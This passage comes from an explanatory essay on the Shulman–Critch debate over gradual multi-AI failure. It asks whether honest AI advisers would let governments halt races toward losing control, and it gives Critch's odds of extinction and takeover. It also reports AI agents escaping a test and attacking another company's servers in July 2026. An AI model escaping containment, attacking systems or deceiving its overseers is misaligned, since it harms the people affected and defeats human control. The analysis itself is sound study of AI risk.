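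Shulman wrote that these states regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and that they have managed not to destroy one another with nuclear weapons. If single-system alignment works well enough that an AI adviser will not lie to its own government about a coming catastrophe, the advisers would tell leaders that unregulated AI havens or a conflict between the great powers would probably kill them and everyone else. At home, they would help the government detect and suppress any AI company or product that tried to overthrow it.

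The major powers are few enough to bargain with one another, and they could accept a large economic sacrifice and still remain ahead of everyone smaller. Shulman expected their leaders to be strongly motivated, as they are to avoid nuclear war, because their own lives would be at stake. He contrasted this with climate policy, where a government has to make sacrifices now to benefit the whole world later. He allowed that a few governments would no longer be able to force a halt if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers in AI or weapons of mass destruction before anyone could prevent it.

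Shulman concluded that good single-system alignment basically blocks Critch's scenarios, but he did not claim that it makes the world safe. The United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

This is the most serious objection to the last part of the stories, because even if firms compete as described, someone with power over them can end the competition. It also addresses the worry that dangerous firms would move to permissive countries. A small state that attracted them with loose rules would depend on larger states for chips and markets, and those states could cut it off. The objection is weaker if the permissive country is itself a great power.

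### Critch's answer and his odds

Critch replied by asking Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race each other to give up control. He then gave his own odds. He put the chance at 10 per cent or more that, within this century, two or more cultures would each keep reducing their control over their technology, and the safety of what it does, until humanity died out against its will. For a takeover of the world by a single system he gave at most about 3 per cent. Both numbers, he said, had fallen considerably over the previous three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such risks and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. He showed no calculation for either. (His 50 per cent of 2024 is for a similar kind of ending, but it is a central estimate, where the 10 per cent was a minimum.)

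Critch answered that leaders may never get a moment that calls for action. He intended the gradual change in his story of the two societies to contrast with Shulman's picture. In the 2023 retelling, change across the whole web is also so slow that people find it hard to act together until it is irreversible.

Officials who compare each year with the last would miss gradual change, but a good forecaster should not, since thirty small steps are as easy to add up as one large one. Critch's answer therefore works for governments without honest and competent AI advisers, but Shulman's objection assumes that governments have such advisers. It is still unclear how leaders would react to the forecast. A warning that they will be dead next year would resemble warnings about nuclear war. A warning of a 10 per cent chance that the process ends in disaster in forty years would be much more like those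 about climate change, which governments have not stopped despite decades of good forecasts.

Another commenter questioned whether the AI advisers would be competent. Leaders might see AI systems excel at many tasks and wrongly assume the systems are just as good at strategy. The systems could then give disastrous advice without any deception. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to systems so bad at forecasting. The commenter was less sure and pointed out that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

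Sammy Martin raised a related doubt about the slow stories in general, which require people to keep failing to coordinate for a long time despite having reasons and chances to shut the systems down. He knew of no exact historical precedent for that much foolishness, though he thought the response to Covid and the years before the Second World War came close. Fast stories like version 1d require less of this failure, because things go wrong before anyone can respond. Martin therefore considered failures with many AI systems less dangerous if the technology develops slowly, but he thought slowness helps less here than it does against a single rogue system.

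Martin also expected increasingly bad accidents to make people more cautious, as near misses seem to have made governments more careful with nuclear weapons. This has some support from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Holland & Knight report that OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next model, and that Amodei cited the incident as a reason for the industry to slow down. So developers can react within weeks to a dramatic event when everyone knows when it happened and whose software caused it. Gradual changes, such as a board dropping one more check-in or a water table falling another few centimetres, produce no such incident.
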